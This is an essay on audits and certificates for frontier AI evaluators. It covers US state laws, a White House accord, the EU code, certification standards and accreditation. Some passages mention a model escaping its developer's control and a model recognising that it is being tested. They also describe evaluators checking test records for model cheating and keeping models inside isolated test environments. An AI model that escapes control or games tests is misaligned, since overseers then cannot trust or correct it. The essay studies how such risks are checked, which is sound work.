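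A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A model that leaves drug allergies out of patient records doesn't fit any of these, however many patients it harms, so the Portuguese hospital could read the whole audit report without learning anything about that danger. The auditor also doesn't have to test the model.

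Under the rules, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. An auditor could use the accountants' general standard for assurance work, which sets out how to gather evidence but includes no test of whether a safety framework is adequate.

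These rules resemble the beginnings of an accountants' independence code, but they do not limit how much of its income an auditor may earn from one developer, require auditors to be rotated, or explicitly ban an auditor from auditing a framework it helped to write. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which may embarrass some firms into turning down such audits.

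The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer may insist that she read them on its premises and take no notes. This is sensible for instructions to a dangerous experiment, but it would seriously handicap her if she later had to defend her conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy.

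Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of any covered company's revenue. The penalties apply to developers, for violations such as skipping the audit or breaking their own framework. An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the Act, and no agency is responsible for inspecting auditors' files. Because an honest report could expose a developer to a fine for breaking its framework, developers have a reason to prefer lenient auditors.

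### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

California passed two complementary laws in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified for the Californian ones. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. In that respect, registration works like a licence, as it does with the PCAOB. How much a client can learn from the register depends on what applicants have to prove.

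The second law, SB 813, deals with the missing standards. The state's Government Operations Agency is to bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", a common American term for outside auditors of AI.

Virginia is further behind. HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license these organisations and recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, Virginia's law gives evaluators no new duties and sets no penalties.

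California may also influence the Illinois audits. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so auditors will probably do much of their work for Illinois there. If that work counts as an AI audit under AB 1405, the auditors will have to be on California's register. Engineers who work across borders face the same registration problem.

### An accord and three bills in Washington

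On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It has four layers:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
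- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no new legal duty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." American auditors worked under a fairly similar arrangement until 2002, although their oversight board included outsiders.

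The companies agreed on dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each of them has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they have to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House says they will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

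The minimum standards apply to the companies' controls, not to the auditors. They are due a month after the companies hire their auditors, although auditors need standards to check against. A company could hire a firm in December, write its standards with the firm's advice in January and then have the same firm audit them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined.

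Congress has not yet passed a law that would fill this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so taxpayers would pay for something close to what Amodei suggested.

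Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but criticized it for lacking "truly independent verification" and records made at the time of the events. Trahan has revised the bill since he wrote in August, so his criticism may not apply to the current text.

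### Europe asks for tests of the model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose.

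Developers can sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. The evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models, and good information security.

A developer can do without external evaluators in two main cases: if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

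Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and so has made no commitment to the EU to use an outside evaluator, although it has promised Washington an outside auditor. The code is voluntary, but the Act is law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

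### Would one evaluator qualify under all the rules?

| Rule | What the outsider does | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits the developer's compliance with the Act, every year from 2028 | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer, and the reverse |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Any AI audit | Anyone on the state register, with standards still to come from working groups |
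| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | The state is studying a licence |
| White House Accord | Assesses whether the company's safety controls work | An independent external auditor or evaluator, without further definition |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests the model for systemic risks | An independent evaluator with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good security |

A large accounting firm could probably meet Illinois's requirements by contracting a few specialists in frontier models. Its usual work prepares it well to assess the developer's internal controls and whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority, which the rest of the required report must cover. The same firm might not qualify in Europe, where an evaluator has to be good at testing models. A non-profit like METR specializes in testing models, but it would have to learn how to audit a company's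 compliance or hire people who know how. Either could meet the Accord's loose description.

The independence rules also differ in how they would treat the evaluation firm's engineer from the earlier example, who helped to train the model and still owns shares in its developer. The accountants' code would keep him off the team. Illinois bars an auditor with a financial interest in the developer, but it is unclear whether that covers one employee's shares. The Act would require the report to disclose his earlier job if it counts as a conflict of interest, but wouldn't remove him from the team for it. The Accord leaves the question to the company that hires the firm.

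All these rules also let the developer pay for the evaluation, except where a government does it itself. Auditors paid this way can be third parties in the ISO/IEC sense, but not in the stricter sense used by Groves and colleagues.

Even an evaluator who qualified in every jurisdiction could not count on all of them accepting the same work. The Illinois bill lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, if the state has designated that law and it also requires independent audits. The bill has no such provision for the laws of other states or Europe, so a developer that has paid for external tests under the European code would still need an Illinois audit. Some duplication is unavoidable because the tests assess a model and the audit assesses a company, but much of the evidence would be the same.

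### "A profession that does not exist"

According to a Chicago Tribune column reposted by Bramwell (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, the Illinois Act orders an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist". This is largely accurate. No agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of an advanced model, as Krywko reported, and the skills are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one will go unexamined. People qualified to fill these positions could also work for the developers.

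History also supports the complaint. In 1933, when Congress began to require independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, New York had been licensing accountants since 1896. Lawmakers could rely on people whom the states had already examined, while Illinois has no comparable group to rely on.

Defenders of the law can answer that the skills exist but are split between two groups. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers misuse them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Desai thinks that the work needs both and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Mixed teams could do a reasonable job before a dedicated profession exists. The Illinois wording allows such teams, since the auditor can contract for expertise it lacks.

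Illinois also left almost eighteen months between the signature and the first audits, which is a short time to train specialists but long enough for firms to recruit and for somebody to draft standards. The six companies in the Accord gave themselves about three months.

Europe's code excuses developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, evidently because its drafters foresaw a shortage. This is more realistic than a rule nobody can meet, but it gives developers that don't want an evaluator little reason to search hard.

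Requiring audits by law can also create a supply of auditors, as the court order in Gujarat did, but without checks their reports were unreliable. AI audit firms will probably appear just as readily once developers have to hire them, so a shortage of auditors may be a smaller problem than a lack of anyone to check their work. California, Virginia and Britain are starting with registers, standards or skills. These measures may produce better auditors, but they don't yet require any developer to hire one.

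The order matters because the first contracts will help define what an AI auditor is. The Accord's companies have to choose their auditors by 31 December 2026, before any of these rules defines a good one. When Illinois begins requiring "demonstrated competence" a year later, the firms that the developers picked will have the best evidence of it.

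## What would a certificate for AI evaluators have to prove?

A developer that has to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 can ask the candidates for references and past reports, but there is no recognised qualification in testing advanced models. Several organisations sell certificates in AI auditing or governance, and others are working out what a proper certificate should contain. Its usefulness to a buyer would depend mainly on what the exam tests and how quickly that material goes out of date.

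### A person, a process or a firm

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. Suppose the Portuguese hospital wants someone to check how often a model leaves drug allergies out of patient records. A personal certificate would show that the evaluator knew how to design a fair test when she took the exam. A process certificate would show that her firm has a sound procedure for counting omissions, and accreditation would show that the firm is competent and impartial.

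A certificate that covers only the evaluator, the procedure or the firm leaves a gap. A qualified evaluator can do poor work if her firm gives her too little time. An untrained employee can follow a good procedure and still pick records that are too easy. A well-run firm may have nobody who knows how doctors write about allergies.

The government decided against certifying assurance processes first. Assurance firms often tailor their work to the client, so it is hard to say which process a certificate would cover. Certification is also slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have stayed out because of the cost. The government also worried that certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't.

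Firms were difficult to certify for a similar reason, since they sell such different services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all. The government thought the most feasible step for now was to certify their management systems, which shows only that a firm works consistently. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, often requires only that a procedure exist. One auditor said that a company could comply with some of the standard's criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount. A management certificate for evaluators could have the same weakness.

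Some people want to start approving firms sooner. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute should help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the national accreditor, could then approve those that meet them. The paper also describes how the institute lost access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. A certificate would not protect a firm from losing access in the same way.

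### Britain's plan for a profession

The government thought that professionalisation, meaning certificates or registration for individuals, had the greatest near-term potential, but warned that it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately. The market was young, and the boundaries between AI assurance and cybersecurity, data science or privacy work were unsettled. Certificates also depend on training courses, and there were few. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that assurance firms mostly train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* says that there is no university course in AI assurance and that people teach themselves.

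The government suggested starting any certificate with auditing, which it considered relatively mature, but research on AI audits shows that even the auditor's role is unsettled.

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is supposed to write the promised code of ethics and skills framework, started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It is led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, and has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other founding members include the standards body BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. No AI developer or commercial evaluation firm is a founding member, but companies can contribute through an advisory group run by the technology trade association techUK.

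BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

- A framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires.
- A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it.
- Requirements for the information that assurance providers need from their clients.
- Recommendations on data standards and on making the British rules compatible with those of other countries.
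- Recommendations on the profession's future, including whether to certify people or register them.

The last item means Britain is unlikely to have an official certificate before the second half of 2027. By then, the six companies in the White House Accord should have had auditors for months.

The consortium has apparently published neither the code nor the skills framework yet, though it is only six months into a one-year term. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described both as underway and still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. At the end of November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) said only that the consortium was "driving work on the profession".

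Other groups are drawing up their own lists. UKAS says that the AIQI Consortium, an international AI standards and accreditation group, is establishing skills frameworks for AI assessors. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a framework of roles and skills on 30 September 2026. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Casovan introduces it as a guide to who is responsible for AI within organisations. That would help a hospital hire someone to manage its AI, but testing a developer's model from outside is a different job.

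### What fifteen practitioners agreed on

Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen people who between them had experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards and training. The interviewees agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each a person needs and how to apply it.

Very few people are good at all three, so Groves and colleagues conclude that a team of specialists would work better than one generalist. That makes a personal certificate harder to interpret, because the hospital would have to know whether the team covers all three areas. The specialists also have to understand one another. For example, a lawyer may know that a system must not disadvantage disabled patients, but somebody has to turn that requirement into a number that a technician can measure.

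The study recommends certificates made up of modular "tracks". An evaluator might take a common core and then add a track in medical systems or cyberattacks. The main argument for tracks is that AI systems differ too much for one exam. One participant said that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. The figure is one person's impression, but someone who has only checked hiring tools for bias would probably struggle to test whether an agent can break into a network.

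Tracks would also stop people from using a general certificate as proof of expertise they lack. Groves and colleagues warn that someone with a general certificate may believe it equips her for a specialised sector and approve a system that is dangerous there. If the hospital's evaluator had completed only the common core, her certificate should show that clearly.

A dozen different tracks may confuse buyers, and small firms can't afford a specialist for each. One interviewee wanted something general enough to last in a fast-moving field but precise enough to be meaningful. Buckley also asks the government for "flexible certification pathways" but doesn't choose a design.

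The interviewees disagreed most about who should issue the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to back the certifier, since otherwise the first organisation to issue certificates might run the scheme for its own benefit. Some of the fifteen interviewees would profit from certification, so the broad support for it is less impressive than it looks.

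The British consortium, led by BCS, has a similar conflict of interest. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and it brings its own "certification expertise" to the consortium (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). Its deputy president, Emma Logan, said in September that four out of five members in a BCS survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). The demand may be real, but BCS would be an obvious supplier of that training or certification.

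The best evaluators may also choose not to get certified. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that many people in the field already have plenty of expertise and don't need another certificate. If only newcomers take the exam, clients may come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. Another interviewee proposed separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners, which could help if an assessor judged candidates for the higher level by reading their past reports.

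### How to build a sound certificate

ISO/IEC 17024 is a standard for organisations that certify people. Accreditors use it to judge certifiers in many occupations, and a new edition came out on 31 March 2026. It covers how a certifier should determine what an evaluator needs to know and how to test it, but doesn't specify the knowledge itself.

The certifier starts with a job analysis, asking people who do the work what tasks they perform, how often, and how much harm a mistake would do. The exam then has to cover those tasks in sensible proportions. Without this step, examiners tend to test whatever is easy to ask about, such as the date a law took effect.

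Next, the certifier chooses a suitable test for each skill. A written exam can show whether an evaluator understands confidence intervals, but testing whether she can uncover a model's hidden abilities requires a practical exam in which she works with a model.

The pass mark should reflect competence, not how many people the certifier wants to pass. The standard leaves the method open. In a common method, experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate her chance of answering each question correctly. If their average estimates for four questions are 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, she would be expected to get 2.8 right, so the pass mark is 70%.

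A longer exam also separates good evaluators from weak ones more reliably. Suppose the examiners hide ten flaws in a model, and the candidate has to find seven. A good evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a weak one has a 50% chance. If each flaw is an independent test, the good evaluator passes 88% of the time and the weak one 17%. With twenty flaws and a pass mark of fourteen, the good evaluator passes 91% of the time and the weak one 6%. But the longer exam would take about twice as long and cost more to prepare.

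The certifier also has to keep training separate from examining, because a company that sells a preparation course loses customers if its students keep failing. Under the 2012 edition, the certifier may not make its own course the only way into the exam, and a trainer normally can't examine her own students until two years after the course.

Finally, a certificate has to expire. The holder renews it by passing another exam, proving recent practice or continuing her training, and the certifier can withdraw it for misconduct. A lifetime certificate would be of little use in AI, where someone who last tested a model in 2023 could have outdated skills by 2026.

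According to Melconian's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026), most changes in the new edition of the standard are gradual, such as stronger rules on impartiality, but it also has the first requirements for certifiers that use AI. Certifiers must monitor and validate the AI's results and keep humans in charge, and accreditors will probably ask whether candidates were told about the AI. Melconian runs a company that works for certifiers, so he has a commercial interest in making them worry about this. Still, these requirements would matter particularly for AI evaluators, because if a certifier used a developer's model to mark the exams, that developer's product would help choose the people who evaluate it.

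The standard can't prevent all cheating, as the cases of EY and KPMG staff show. AI evaluators are harder to examine because they would normally use AI in their work. Banning it would make the exam unrealistic, but allowing it could let the AI pass the exam for the candidate. One solution is to let candidates use any tool in the practical part, then question them about what they did and why.

### What is on sale now

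Two kinds of certificate come closest to what an auditor of AI developers might show a client. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Several training and certification companies sell lead auditor certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard under which Anthropic's management system is certified.

| | ISACA's AAIA | ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certificates |
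|---|---|---|
| Job covered | Auditing AI systems, and using AI in audits | Auditing an organisation's AI management system |
| Who can take the exam | People who already hold a recognised audit qualification | Usually anyone who takes the course, though the full title may require experience |
| Exam | Multiple choice | Usually a written exam after a course of about five days |
| Training and examining | ISACA sells study materials, but candidates can prepare elsewhere | Often the same company does both |
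| Renewal | Continuing education | Depends on the provider |
| Practical test on a frontier model | No | No |

AAIA does better on the steps in the standard. ISACA has decades of experience with exams, and its older certificate for IT auditors, the CISA, is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. But accreditors approve each certificate separately, so the CISA's accreditation doesn't cover AAIA. The lead auditor certificates vary so much that a client would have to check who issued one and whether that company also taught the course.

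Neither AAIA nor the lead auditor certificates show that the holder can evaluate a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. AAIA covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. A candidate could pass without ever having tried to make a model do something dangerous. The lead auditor certificates concern a company's procedures, so they hardly deal with the behaviour of any particular model.

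They are still relevant to the Illinois law, because checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework resembles auditing a management system. But the specialists who judge the quality of the developer's tests would have no certificate.

Groves and colleagues also mention schemes run by BABL AI, ForHumanity and the IAPP. BABL AI and ForHumanity train AI auditors and certify them under their own programmes, a combination that ISO/IEC 17024 treats as a threat to impartiality. The IAPP's certificate is for people who govern AI, usually inside a company. Some of these courses may be excellent, but a client would find it hard to tell.

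### A dangerous-capability evaluation, task by task

Suppose an evaluator has to find out whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could do serious harm if someone asked it to or if it acted on its own. A simplified job analysis might look like this:

| Task | Skill | How an examiner could test it | How soon the skill dates |
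|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which attacks to test and what result counts as dangerous | Knowing how real attackers work | Oral exam about a described company network | 2 to 3 years |
| Choose or write the test tasks | Seeing whether a task is realistic, solvable and absent from the training data | Hand over a set of tasks, some of them faulty, and ask which to drop | 1 to 2 years |
| Get the model to do its best | Writing instructions and building tools for the model | Practical exam on an older model whose best score is known | Under a year |
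| Keep the model inside the test environment | Isolating computers and networks | Ask the candidate to find the gaps in a prepared environment | 1 to 2 years |
| Look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test | Reading long records of the model's actions | Plant problems in real records | About a year |
| Work out how much the results prove | Statistics | Written exam | Decades |
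| Write the report | Stating limits and awkward results clearly | Supply a complete file with one embarrassing result in it | 5 years or more |
| Deal with a developer that wants changes | Ethics and independence rules | Interview about a difficult case | 5 years or more |

The times in the last column are rough guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them. Their order is more reliable, because statistics hardly changes while the best way to instruct a model can change with each release.

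The most damaging skill for an evaluator to lack is elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best. An unskilled evaluator may give up after a few simple instructions and report that the model can't break into a network, although a patient attacker could get it to do so. The developer has little reason to challenge this mistake because it makes the model look safer.

Examiners could test elicitation with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, because they can keep an unchanged copy. If experienced teams got that model to solve 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a candidate who gets it to solve only 12 in the time allowed has failed to bring out much of its ability. Candidates could prepare by reading about the model, so the examiners would have to use a new one regularly and pay experienced teams to establish its best score each time.

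Inspect, the free evaluation software from the AI Security Institute, could make such exams cheaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard and point out that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. With a common tool, examiners could compare candidates' records more easily. But an exam that depended too much on Inspect would measure familiarity with one program and become outdated when the program did.

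Candidates are easier to test on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. An examiner can build a fake company network for candidates to attack, but shouldn't give them instructions for making a dangerous virus to see whether they can spot the important step. A certificate for biological evaluations would need harmless stand-ins for such instructions, or background checks on candidates before the exam.

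### Can a certificate keep up?

The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 replaced one that had lasted almost fourteen years. Certifiers accredited by ANAB, the American accreditor, have to declare by 1 October 2027 how they comply with it and finish the transition by 31 March 2029, Melconian reports. They have three years to adopt new rules on running exams, and in that time the elicitation skills in the table could go out of date three times or more.

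This comparison is a little unfair because the standard governs the certifier's procedures, not its questions, so a certifier can replace every question next month and remain accredited. The delay comes from repeating the job analysis, writing and trying out new tasks, and setting a new pass mark. ISACA updated the content of the CISA exam in 2019 and again in 2024, a reasonable pace for a profession that changes slowly.

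A certificate for AI evaluators could have parts with different expiry dates. The core, covering statistics, report writing and ethics, might last five years, while the track on cyberattacks might require a new practical exam every year. A hospital could then see whether an evaluator's technical skills were current, which it can't tell from a certificate with a single date.

Annual exams would be expensive, however, because there are few frontier evaluators to share the cost. If a practical exam cost €300,000 a year to prepare and mark, and 200 people took it, each would pay €1,500. With 30 candidates, the fee would be €10,000. Thirty answers would also be too few for a certifier to learn much about whether a question is fair. A government could subsidise the exam, or several countries could share it.

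### Are the methods too unsettled to examine?

Some people would say it is too early to certify evaluators because they don't yet agree on how to test a frontier model. An exam would then reward whatever methods were popular among its writers. Evaluators might keep using those methods after better ones appeared, because their certificates depended on them. The UK government raised the same worry about certifying processes.

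There is good evidence that AI testing methods are unsettled. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, which looks after Britain's measurement standards, asked for evidence on AI testing to help its new Centre for AI Measurement decide which testing problems to work on first, according to Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. An examiner can hardly claim to have the answers to these problems while the national measurement experts are still deciding where to start.

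Even so, some answers are wrong whichever method an evaluator prefers. If the model attacks the test network 20 times and fails every time, she would be wrong to report that it can't succeed. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1%, she would need about 300 failures in a row. The difference matters if an attacker can try a thousand times. Examiners could ask about this today and expect the question to still be valid in twenty years.

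Examiners could also already test candidates on conduct and record-keeping. Whatever the best way to evaluate a model turns out to be, an evaluator should record every attempt, including those that went badly, and note the exact version of the model. She should disclose who paid for the work and know what to do if the developer threatens to withdraw access unless she tones down her report. The accountants' code already covers much of this, and examiners could turn its five threats to independence into AI cases. For Logan, professionalism includes a duty to challenge something even when doing so is awkward, and an interviewer can at least find out whether a candidate recognises when that duty applies.

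An exam on conduct alone has two problems. People can know the right answer and still do the wrong thing, as Gujarat's certified auditors did when they made up their readings. And a hospital manager who sees the word "certified" may assume that the evaluator knows how to test models. The certifier could prevent that misunderstanding by calling the credential a registration and stating on the register that it hasn't tested the person's technical skills. That would make the credential less impressive and harder to sell, so a certifier that depends on fees might prefer a vaguer name.

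Registration would matter more if evaluators could lose it. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought regulators could act against evaluators who break professional norms. The British consortium's plan calls for "standards for behaviour, independence and accountability" and probably a register, but doesn't yet name anyone to investigate complaints. If the developer got its softer sentence and the hospital found out, the hospital would need somewhere to send the evidence.

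## Which international structure would suit AI evaluators?

The hospital's evidence could concern an evaluator in London and a developer in California. A British complaints office would be little help if its decisions had no effect elsewhere. Evaluators could found their own international federation, join the accountants' system, or work under the accreditors who already check certifiers. Governments could also create an inspectorate for evaluators, or have their own AI institutes do more of the testing.

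### A federation of their own

Each country's evaluators would set up a national body. A new federation would write a common ethics code and syllabus, and would check the national bodies. If its checks were as thorough as those of the engineers' Washington Accord, a company in Texas could trust a British certificate without investigating the exam behind it.

Several groups are working on parts of such a structure. The consortium led by BCS could grow into a British national body. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it already has a common standard, AEF-1. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer, rules out payment that depends on the result, and leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator.

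The Forum's eight founders are all organisations in the United States or Britain that study or test AI, so it is closer to a trade association than to a federation of national bodies. A federation would probably start with one or two members, and most other countries would have to train evaluators before they could join.

### The accountants' offer

The accountants could start sooner, because they already have national bodies. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, which has a foreword by IFAC's chief executive, Lee White, sets out their case. An accountancy firm could examine how a developer manages its AI, compare that with ISO/IEC 42001 and sign a conclusion under the IAASB's general assurance standard. The firm would follow the international ethics code's rules on independence. Germany's institute of auditors has had a voluntary standard for auditing AI systems since at least 2023.

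White describes accountants as "already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data" and exercise sound judgement. This claim is convincing for evaluating a developer's internal controls, but less so for testing its model. ACCA and EY accept that credible assessments require technical knowledge of AI, and warn that vague criteria can make assurance impossible. For example, an accountant cannot assess whether a model is "trustworthy" until someone defines the word.

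The paper doesn't limit the work to accountants, but EY sells such assessments and IFAC represents the people who would do them. Britain's audit regulator already worries about a related temptation, and has told firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients extra services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

AI evaluators can borrow accountants' methods without joining their profession. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment designed at Carnegie Mellon University. It includes interviews with everyone from managers to users, a rubric of good practice, and a report template based on accounting. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their opinions. The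 early results were encouraging, but neither system was a frontier model.

### The accreditation chain

Accreditors already have a way to recognise checks done abroad. Accreditors from other countries check UKAS, just as UKAS checks certifiers. Accreditors that pass this peer evaluation can sign an arrangement to recognise results from each other's approved firms.

Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run the arrangement. It replaced two associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certification, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Global ACI is a non-profit registered in New Zealand, and six regional groups support the peer evaluations. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, Global ACI's first members include 156 accreditation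 bodies.

The arrangement gets its legal force from the laws that refer to it. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) therefore offers governments a model clause requiring certificates and test results to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard. If Portugal put the clause into its rules for hospital software, a Portuguese hospital could accept a report from an accredited firm in Britain or Brazil on the same terms as one from a Portuguese firm.

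The newest link for AI is ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new market and that the standard sets competence criteria for the certifiers' staff. To develop its approvals, UKAS watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, with seven in the first group and twelve more in the second.

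Accreditation did not cover individuals when the UK government looked at it in 2025. UKAS has since extended its accreditation of PECB, a certification company, to certificates for people who audit AI management systems.

These approvals still cover management systems, not tests of models. Accreditors could approve AI testing firms under the general standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, but they would need agreed test methods first.

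The AIQI Consortium, which UKAS set up with the City of London and a trade association for testing companies, is working on this gap. Its members include accreditors, certifiers, standards bodies and research institutes. *Current AIQI Work Programs*, published by the consortium, lists a product-centred assurance framework as one workstream. The consortium's chair, Adam Leon Smith, wants countries to recognise each other's AI certificates. IAF joined in June 2025 (IAF, 2025), and the consortium says Global ACI encourages its own members to take part.

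### An inspector for the evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, goes further than the accreditors by proposing a scale for how much an audit proves and a public body to police auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, led the paper, and more than forty people contributed.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

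| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What she could still miss | When the paper expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | Already in use |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's inner workings, incident records and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
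| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

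At level 1 the auditor could run her own patient records through the model and count the missing allergies, but she would have to trust the developer about which version hospitals receive. At level 2 she would check that the tested version matches the one on sale and repeat some of the developer's tests, so she could catch a developer that had published only its best results. At level 3 she would follow major training runs as they happened. At level 4 she would assume the developer is trying to cheat. Brundage and his colleagues think this level might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

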